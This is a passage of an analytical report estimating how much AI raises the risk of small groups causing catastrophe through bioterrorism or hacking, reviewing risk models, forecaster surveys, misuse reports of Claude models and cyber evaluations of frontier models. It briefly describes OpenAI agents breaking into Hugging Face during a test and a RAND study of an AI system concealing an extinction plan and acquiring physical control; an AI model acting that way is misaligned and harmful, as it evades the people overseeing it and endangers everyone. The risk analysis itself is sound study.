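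In the AI scenario, the risk from biologists doubles and the risk from science graduates grows 22-fold. Science graduates account for about two thirds of the total increase, people without a science degree for a fifth, and biologists for an eighth. Trials with beginners, like Active Site's, therefore help estimate how much risk AI could add, but they are of little use for estimating most of the risk that already exists.

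The AI scenario assumes a trial result at Righetti's alarm level, a rise of ten percentage points in science graduates' success. On its own, that result explains only part of the jump from 0.16% to 1.13%:

| Change, added to those in the rows above | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No further help from AI | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success doubles | 0.59% |
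| Everyone else's success rises tenfold | 0.68% |
| Graduates and everyone else become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

A trial of graduates would measure only the change from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's judgement about what else would happen if AI were that good. Nearly half of the whole increase comes from his assumption that people would be more willing to try once they knew AI made success more likely. That is plausible, but no laboratory trial could confirm it. The assumption has such a large effect only because the other changes have already raised the risk. If people became twice as willing to try but no more capable, the risk would rise by just 0.04 percentage points.

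Coaching in planning does not raise the estimate, although the scenario's name mentions it. Without AI, only exceptional people succeed in the laboratory, and they are also good at overcoming practical obstacles. With AI, less exceptional people would also succeed in the laboratory, but they would do worse outside it. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out this disadvantage.

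The same model can give a rough estimate of how much the AI of mid-2025 affected the risk. The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial was that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. If AI increased the chance of completing the whole job by the same factor for everyone except the biologists, the yearly risk would rise from 0.16% to about 0.18%. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for the models of late 2026.

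### Which inputs matter most?

Righetti gives 90% ranges for the share of biologists and the share of science graduates who would try an attack. Both run from a tenth of his central estimate to ten times it. The table below uses the ends of these ranges for one group at a time. It also halves the chance that an attack takes off, which puts it at the bottom of his range.

| Input changed | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Increase |
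|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
| Biologists a tenth as likely to try | 0.05% | 0.9% | 17-fold |
| Biologists ten times as likely to try | 1.2% | 3.2% | 3-fold |
| Science graduates a tenth as likely to try | 0.13% | 0.5% | 4-fold |
| Science graduates ten times as likely to try | 0.44% | 7.3% | 17-fold |
| Attacks take off half as often | 0.08% | 0.6% | 7-fold |

Today's risk depends mostly on how many biologists want to cause an epidemic, and the risk with AI depends mostly on how many science graduates do. The chance that an attack causes an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow change both risks by the same proportion, so neither affects how many times larger AI makes the risk. People who disagree about whether a known virus could cause an epidemic can therefore still agree on how much AI would multiply the risk.

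In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, so Righetti raises the chance that an attack starts an epidemic to 30% and the death toll to 10 million. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to about 52,000, almost entirely because the epidemics are deadlier.

### How many deaths should we expect?

Multiplying the six inputs gives about 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. These are twice Righetti's figures because he reports the median of his simulations. The median without AI was 2,000 deaths a year, but some simulations gave far more.

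To compare this risk with others, a government would need the average number of deaths rather than the median. When a few simulations give enormous numbers, the average is well above the median. Righetti models most of his uncertain inputs with lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail. If the results are also lognormal, the 90% ranges he reports imply averages about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. The AI coach would then add about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with Righetti's headline figure of 12,000.

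The larger number makes the case for safeguards look stronger, but it also depends more on the simulations with the least evidence behind them, the extreme ones in which several inputs are near the top of their ranges at once.

### What do other forecasters think?

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model in spring 2025 and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% in the AI scenario, with 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths respectively. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, which may have kept them near his numbers.

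The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. On several inputs, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The specialists' median risk tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Each median comes from a separate question, so the combination may not match any one specialist's views.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a larger group for forecasts that could be checked against results. In their Forecasting Research Institute survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the Active Site trial before anyone knew them.

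| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected AI to help far more than it did. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, but the groups were small and the differences between them are not statistically significant.

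Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that AI gave novices no measurable advantage in the trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Presumably the change was small because most of the risk they had in mind did not come from novices using AI. The question included laboratory accidents, and it did not exclude states or trained scientists.

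The forecasters then imagined a new trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. With that fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the yearly risk of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a twofold increase. Similarly, in Righetti's model, the total risk would rise by a factor of 1.8 if AI made science graduates five times as likely to succeed and changed nothing else.

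But a rise from 5% to 25% is also a gain of 20 percentage points, twice Righetti's alarm level. If science graduates' success in his model rose by 20 points, from 1% to 21%, the total risk would be about five times as high. So the same trial result could mean a doubling of the total risk or a fivefold increase, and nobody knows which, because it depends on whether the ratio or the difference in points carries over from the trial to real attackers.

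The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI has improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected.

Specialists in AI risk give much higher figures. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 of them for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous reasons. On average, they gave a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% a year, about thirty times Righetti's baseline.

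The two figures measure different things. The Delphi category covers governments' autonomous weapons and every kind of cyberattack as well as lone attackers. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost over $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy, so a single very expensive cyberattack would qualify.

The Delphi figures may also be too high. Participants put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks they considered, including false information. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, that participants rated only the risks they specialised in, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Although the study is good evidence that these specialists consider weapons and cyberattacks one of the most serious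 risks from AI, it is poor evidence of how likely a lone attacker is to start an epidemic.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones?

Righetti left states and organised groups out of his model, so it can't show whether lone attackers are the main danger. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compared strong and weak actors in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They treat a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and actors with more "power" have a better chance at every step. In their model, actors with little power vastly outnumber those with a lot.

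As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and all are equally likely to try. Suppose also that a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step, and a weak actor has a 30% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Share of successful attacks by weak actors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 7 | 31% |
| 10 | 2% |

Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern. A biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the most likely source. AI could cause this shift by doing some of the steps itself or by making weak actors better at every step. In the example, raising their chance of success at each step from 30% to 60% would give them about 95% of the successes, even with ten steps.

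The shift is much the same in Righetti's model, where biologists account for most of the risk today and science graduates would account for most of it with AI. Both models are weak in that they multiply the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent, when a person who is good at one step is usually good at the next.

Sandberg and Nelson add that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. Someone who finds nine steps easy but has a one-in-a-thousand chance at the tenth will almost always fail, and AI that helps only with the nine easy steps would barely improve their chances. In a reply, Montague (2023) summarises their paper as finding that weak actors, as a class, make up most of the danger. This matches the paper's result for short chains of steps, but not its general result. Montague also stresses the paper's warning that a single much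 harder step could change who the main threat is.

Nelson has since argued that AI companies concentrate too much on lone attackers. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, say the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model". They want more attention paid to states and terrorist groups. This is a fair criticism of the field's priorities, but it doesn't imply that Righetti's estimates are too high, since he offers them only as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

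### Should anyone rely on such numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that without comparable past events to count, a probability is largely a guess, and writing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement. They call this laundering speculation "through pseudo-quantification". They accept that waiting for firm evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but add that governments have to set priorities and sensibly spend little time on risks such as alien invasion.

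The objection was made to estimates of human extinction from AI, which has no precedent. An epidemic started by a lone attacker has no precedent either, but parts of the calculation can draw on records of how many people have biology doctorates and how many people epidemics kill. The objection still applies fully to estimates of the share of people who would try and of whether any known design would work.

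Righetti himself notes that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism, which also supports the objection. Events will not settle the disagreement soon, because twenty years without such an epidemic would be likely whether the yearly risk was 0.15% or 1%.

Righetti defends using a numerical model on the grounds that companies and governments have to decide what to do about AI models anyway. He argues that someone who calls the risk "serious" or "remote" is also guessing about motives and skill, but nobody can see those guesses or tell which of them matter. With a numerical model, critics can replace an input they reject and see how much the answer changes. He keeps the model simple for that reason and gives the qualitative arguments beside each number. He cites Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to support the view that forecasters should explain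 how they reached their forecasts.

This is a better defence of the model than of its headline figures. The calculation shows convincingly that a large improvement in graduates' laboratory skills would matter more than the same improvement in biologists' skills, and that the effect depends heavily on motives. It does not show that the risk is 0.15% a year rather than 0.02% or 1.4%, the ends of Righetti's range. A company could reasonably use the model to decide which trial result should trigger stronger safeguards, but it would have much less justification for using the model to argue that the risk was small enough to accept.

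The largest uncertainty is how many people would try, so more laboratory trials would not narrow the range much. Righetti points out that government agencies may be able to estimate that number better than outside researchers, because they have information about plots that never became public.

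## How much damage could a small group do by hacking with AI?

Estimates of the biological risk depend mostly on how many people would try an attack, which nobody knows. Criminals already attempt millions of hacks a year, so the main uncertainty about hacking is how much damage the worst attack could do. Hacking already causes enormous losses in total, but no single attack has come close to a catastrophe.

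AI is likely to help people with few resources hack before it helps them cause harm in any other way. Novices in the Active Site trial had to do the laboratory work themselves, with advice from a chatbot, and most failed. Hacking requires no laboratory work, because the attack is software that an AI model can write and run by itself. The attacker often learns within seconds whether it worked, and copying a working attack takes almost no effort.

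Hackers can also retry with little effort. Someone with a 0.1% chance of getting into any one organisation has a 63% chance of getting into at least one if they attack 1,000. A biological attacker with the same odds and four attempts a year would need about 170 years to reach a 50% chance of succeeding. But retrying helps much less against a single target, because repeated failures alert a well-run company, and defences that stopped the first hundred attempts will probably stop the next hundred.

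The harm from hacking is also easier to repair than the harm from an epidemic. An organisation can restore its computers from backups and install a fix for the flaw the hackers used. The theft of medical records can't be undone, but most victims are working again within days or weeks.

### The costliest attack so far

NotPetya is the usual benchmark for a very costly attack. This self-spreading program wiped computers around the world in June 2017, starting in Ukraine and reaching multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. A catastrophe, at about $100 billion, would require roughly ten times as much damage.

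The American and British governments blamed NotPetya on Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Six people could easily be a group with few resources, but a government paid these six and protected them from arrest. NotPetya also used hacking tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 is a better precedent for what someone with few resources could do. Onel de Guzman, a young man in Manila, later admitted writing it and said he had only wanted passwords to get online for free. Rough estimates at the time put the damage at between $5 billion and $10 billion. One person without AI may have done nearly as much damage as Russian military intelligence did in 2017. Nobody has come close to causing ten times that damage, although computers have become far more important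 since 2000.

### What have attackers done with AI?

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on people who misused its Claude models. In August 2025 the company described a hacker who, in about a month, used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person could now do what might once have taken a team of skilled hackers.

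Three months later, Anthropic reported a campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the intrusion work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The company's September 2026 report has further cases:

| Attacker | What they achieved with Claude's help |
|---|---|
| One French-speaking activist | Broke into at least four websites and copied about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |
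| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal network | Took data belonging to thousands of organisations by breaking into one software supplier |
| A Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and took personal data from a school-technology company and a government agency |
| A team linked to the Russian state | Targeted more than 20 organisations and copied over 300,000 national identity records |

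The activist and the criminals did work similar to the state-linked team's, and Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer use an attack's sophistication to tell who is behind it. These cases are much stronger evidence that AI replaces skilled labour than anything in the biological cases, because here the models did much of the work. But they don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed without Claude, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) also notes that Anthropic's report gives no overall figures for misuse.

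The damage was small compared with NotPetya's. If all 17 victims of the 2025 hacker had paid the highest ransom demanded, the total would have been $8.5 million, though cleaning up after an attack can cost more than the ransom. Nearly all the harm in these cases came from theft and extortion. The case closest to physical harm involved an energy company, where the criminals claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

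Motives partly explain this. An extortionist needs victims who can pay, and a spy wants to stay hidden, so neither gains from wrecking as many computers as possible. Someone who wanted destruction could do more damage with the same access. The record of AI-assisted hacking is therefore better evidence of what attackers can get into than of the worst they could do once inside.

### How large was the jump with Claude Mythos Preview?

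The hackers in Anthropic's September report used weaker models than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* recounts that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The institute also had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The model was the first to do this, succeeding in three of ten attempts and in six of ten in a later test.

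The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because no staff were watching for intruders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. Stronger evidence about real targets came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

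Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as good and its release had caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

The sceptics were wrong about writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of the confusion arose because some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

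The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help organisations search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a widely used program already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

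Epoch AI nevertheless expected that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. For a group with few resources, a model's ability to write exploits matters more than the number of flaws it finds, because many known flaws stay unfixed for months on some machines. A model that can turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack does the step that used to require an expert.

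### More attackers, more attempts or larger targets?

Two groups of researchers have tried to turn such abilities into estimates of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

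Separating the first two factors shows whether AI adds new criminals or makes existing ones more active. Murray and colleagues estimated each factor without AI, with the best AI of autumn 2025, and with an AI that could do every task in two hacking tests.

The best AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

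Murray and colleagues also asked whether AI would let attackers move on to larger targets, which matters most for catastrophe. In their model, many more attackers targeted small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, but the number targeting large companies changed little. Better AI also drew more attackers in the model towards large facilities for infrastructure such as power and water, but successful attacks grew more slowly on large facilities than on small ones.

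Nine human experts made estimates for only one of these scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. In two of them, AI appeared to reduce the damage, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original data.

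The study's choice of scenarios also makes it less informative about catastrophe. Murray and colleagues left out attacks on critical infrastructure by hobbyists because hobbyists generally can't carry them out today. That is reasonable for a study of existing crime, but it excludes the people whose abilities AI could increase the most. The model also multiplies today's number of attacks, so it gives zero for any kind of attack that nobody has tried yet, however much AI helps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that they did not model rare, extreme losses separately.

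### Why does ordinary crime dominate the estimate?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) estimates how much more harm cyberattacks would do if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It assumes that cybercrime now costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides that total among ten kinds of attack, then adds the attacks that AI would make possible. The estimated increase is $67.9 billion a year, almost three quarters of it from phishing, fraud and other common crime.

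Low-skill intrusion, which means breaking into computers with widely available malicious software, adds $7.2 billion. Attacks that compromise a whole country's systems add almost nothing:

| | Low-skill intrusion | National-scale compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 20 million | 12 |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 15%, or 3 million | 2%, or 0.24 |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 12% | 0.1% |
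| Damage per success | $20,000 | $10 billion |
| Added harm a year | $7.2 billion | $2.4 million |

The added harm from low-skill intrusion is 3,000 times that from national-scale compromise, mostly because its assumed chance of success is 120 times as high. Anterola and colleagues reason that AI would lead less skilled people to attempt national-scale compromises, which need rare access and long periods of stealth, and that nearly all of these attempts would fail. On these figures, AI would cause one extra national-scale compromise about every 4,000 years.

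That may be right, but it is an assumption. If the newcomers succeeded 10% of the time, as the existing attackers do, the added harm from national-scale attacks would be $240 million a year. If AI also raised the number of attempts by 15%, as it does for low-skill intrusion, the harm would be $1.8 billion. If each success also cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, it would be $18 billion, more than twice the figure for low-skill intrusion. With these values, the added harm from national-scale attacks exceeds that from low-skill intrusion only if all three assumptions change.

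The fixed damage per success is the assumption that matters most for the question of catastrophe. No attack in the model can cost more than $10 billion, about as much as NotPetya, so the model could not produce a catastrophic attack even if every attempt succeeded. Existing attackers also seem to succeed too often at the most damaging attacks in the model. Twelve attempts a year with a 10% chance each would mean more than one $10 billion attack a year on average, and the public record contains far fewer. Anterola and colleagues say they chose the figures for each kind of attack so that the total would reach $500 billion.

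The total for common crime could be too high, because it leaves out any help defenders get from AI, which they already use against phishing and fraud. Halving the added harm from the most common crimes would lower the total to about $43 billion. The total could also be too low, because it counts only extra attempts and not any benefit to criminals who would have attacked anyway. If their chances of success rose as much as the model assumes for newcomers, the total would be about $164 billion.

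Either way, this would be a heavy cost spread over millions of victims. Cybercrime already costs several times the $100 billion threshold each year, and few people would call it a catastrophe. The two risk models give good reasons to expect more of the existing kinds of crime, but they can't rule out one very large attack because neither model includes one.

### Critical infrastructure

The clearest way for hacking to cause a catastrophe is a long failure of something millions of people depend on. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack that damages 50 generators and cuts off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. It estimates the economic loss at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

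Real attacks have done much less damage. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. In 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. In 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, and the attack cost its owner about $3 billion that year. Groups with limited resources can therefore already disrupt essential services for a time.

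Hacking has killed few people so far. The economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. To kill tens of thousands, hackers would have to disrupt power, water or medical care far more widely and for far longer than these attacks did.

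Variety has helped protect power stations and water plants. They use different equipment in different arrangements, so attackers had to study each one, and attacking a hundred took far more work than attacking one. AI agents could weaken this protection by doing the studying. Anthropic found that AI had made unfamiliar and obscure systems easy for criminals to understand. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview at first failed in the British institute's simulation of an industrial control system but later succeeded in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had succeeded, though attacking dozens of defended plants at once would be much harder than attacking one simulated plant.

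### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Nearly all banks, websites and software updates depend on the same few methods, so a serious weakness in one method would affect millions of systems at once. It would also take longer to fix than most flaws, because organisations would have to replace the method in every system that used it.

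A very small team can find a weakness in an encryption method. SIKE was a candidate for a new American encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and the idea behind it had been public for more than ten years. In *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (2022), mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to break it. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

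SIKE was not yet in general use, so the discovery did little harm. The attack needed rare mathematical skill but hardly any computing power. If an AI model could supply that skill, a group with few resources could afford to look for a similar weakness in the encryption methods that banks and websites already use.

Replacing a method already in use can take many years. In 2005, researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, which websites used to help prove their identity. The main web browsers did not stop accepting SHA-1 certificates until 2017.

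An attacker who knew of a practical weakness in a method could use it against every organisation that was slow to replace that method. But the attacker would still have to get into a great many systems and stop them from working, because breaking the method doesn't shut anything down by itself. Using the weakness that widely would soon alert defenders to it.

### Access to other weapons

Hacking could also lead to a catastrophe by giving attackers access to more destructive weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* considers cyberattacks unlikely to threaten human existence by themselves, but suggests that they could trigger the use of nuclear weapons or help a group get the information to build a biological weapon.

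Hackers who stole biological information from a laboratory would still have to do the laboratory work, and the evidence that AI helps novices with that is weak. The theft would help trained biologists most, because they could use what they stole.

The risk of someone hacking nuclear weapons systems is harder to assess, because governments keep the details of those systems secret. A hacker might be able to fake a warning of an attack and persuade a government to launch its own missiles. In 1979 a training program made American computers show a large Soviet attack, and officers found the mistake within minutes by checking with radar and satellite stations. A hacker would have to deceive several separate systems at once, as well as the people who check them. This seems far less likely than an attack on a company or a power grid, but the consequences could be so much worse that the risk shouldn't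 be ignored.

### Does recovery limit the loss?

The best argument against a hacking catastrophe is that people start repairing the damage immediately. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days after NotPetya. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers at once. The failure resembled a successful attack on a widely used program. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, about a twentieth of the threshold for a catastrophe.

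The total loss depends on how much stops and on how quickly it starts again. If the lost output halves at regular intervals, then

total loss = loss per day at the start × halving time in days ÷ 0.69

The American economy produces about $82 billion a day. An attack that stopped a tenth of it would at first cost about $8.2 billion a day:

| Time for half of the lost output to return | Total loss |
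|---|---|
| 1 day | $12 billion |
| 3 days | $36 billion |
| 10 days | $119 billion |
| 30 days | $356 billion |

Even an attack of this size, far larger than any so far, would be a catastrophe only if recovery took weeks. The formula is rough because companies can make up some lost sales later, which lowers the total, and shortages can spread to businesses that weren't attacked, which raises it.

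The argument is strong for a single attack that affects only software, but weaker if the attacker also prevents recovery. Nobody was trying to break the computers again after the CrowdStrike accident, but the Russian team in Anthropic's report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The French-speaking activist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. A group that could do this to thousands of organisations at once might keep them offline for much longer than NotPetya did.

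Physical damage also slows recovery, because damaged equipment has to be repaired or replaced rather than restored from a backup. Large generators and transformers are often made to order, and replacing one can take more than a year. Utilities keep some spares and can reroute power, which is enough when a few machines fail but might not be if dozens failed at once.

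## Could a small group end civilisation or humanity?

Being able to kill millions of people doesn't bring a group close to killing everyone. Righetti's 95th-percentile estimate of deaths in an epidemic started by a lone attacker is about 10 million, or about one person in 800. The devastation of civilisation, as Bostrom defines it, would take about 120 times as many deaths and would still leave 85% of people alive.

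An attacker couldn't close this gap by repeating a smaller attack. After the first epidemic, people would keep apart and governments would hunt for the culprits, so the world would be much better prepared for a second. If the attacker released several diseases at once, their victims would overlap. Ten diseases that each killed 10% of those still alive would leave 35% of humanity alive, or about 2.9 billion people.

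### What would extinction take?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not how likely it was to try. They started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out for any such attempt to work.

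Nuclear weapons fitted the hypothesis, because Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Climate change did not quite fit, because a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. But no small group could produce that much gas, let alone hide it.

That leaves disease, which the team considered a plausible extinction threat. They thought that a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle was reaching communities that had cut themselves off. Even a tiny surviving share of 8.2 billion people is a lot of people:

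| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | About the same as |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 billion | World population in 2011 |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | World population in the mid-1970s |
| 90% | 820 million | World population in the late 18th century |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | San Francisco today |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | American Samoa in 1918 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, presumably if enough of them lived near each other and could feed themselves. Such a group might survive a pandemic through isolation, as American Samoa did during the 1918 influenza pandemic. Its governor kept ships' passengers away from the islanders, and nobody there died of the disease. In neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship dock, about a fifth of the population died.

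*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists other obstacles. A few people may have rare genetic resistance. Doctors would look for treatments, and the disease would have to outpace their efforts. Natural selection may also favour milder strains, because a disease that kills its victims quickly has less time to spread. This last obstacle is the least dependable, since a designed disease need not start with the balance between deadliness and spread that evolution would have produced.

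History shows how bad disease can get without causing extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98% of their population after contact with European diseases. The same loss worldwide would leave about 160 million people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached nearly every community on Earth, but no known disease does both.

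Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed. It would have to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding the plan, and keep going without human support. A small group of people could meet the first condition, but the last would be very hard for it. Some killing would have to continue after society had begun to collapse, and by then the group would be short of food and power like everyone else. (An AI system with destructive goals of its own might not have this weakness.)

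### How likely do researchers think it is?

The best-known estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 30. His figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, and includes pandemics caused by war or laboratory accidents as well as terrorism. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the evidence, repeats Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

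Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to know whether preventing extinction was good value for money compared with ordinary biosecurity, so they roughly estimated the risk using three methods. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100.

Their second method started from an official American assessment of research on dangerous viruses. They adjusted it to cover deliberate misuse and research in other countries, which gave a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

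The third method extended the power law in attack sizes. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they used

chance that an attack kills more than x people = 1 ÷ x^0.5

With x at 5 billion, this gives about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year, and that one in ten attacks of that size would end in extinction, so their estimate of the yearly extinction risk is about 1 in 700,000. They did a similar calculation for war.

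| Estimate | Chance over about a century |
|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| 2008 survey, extinction from an engineered pandemic | 1 in 50 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, biological warfare | 1 in 20,000 |
| Research on dangerous viruses | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 600,000 |

Only the terrorism row is specifically about violence by non-state groups, and it is more than 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

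The estimate also has little evidence behind it. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but some of the incidents behind the figure of one attack a year were hoaxes or harmed nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie illustrate the curve with Aum's attacks, which they count as having more than 1,000 casualties, though nearly all of those people survived their injuries. If the curve describes deaths and injuries together, it can't give the chance of 5 billion deaths. The result also depends heavily on the curve's exponent. The severe attacks that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch studied have an exponent of about 1.4, and using that instead of 0.5 would make the risk more than a million times smaller.

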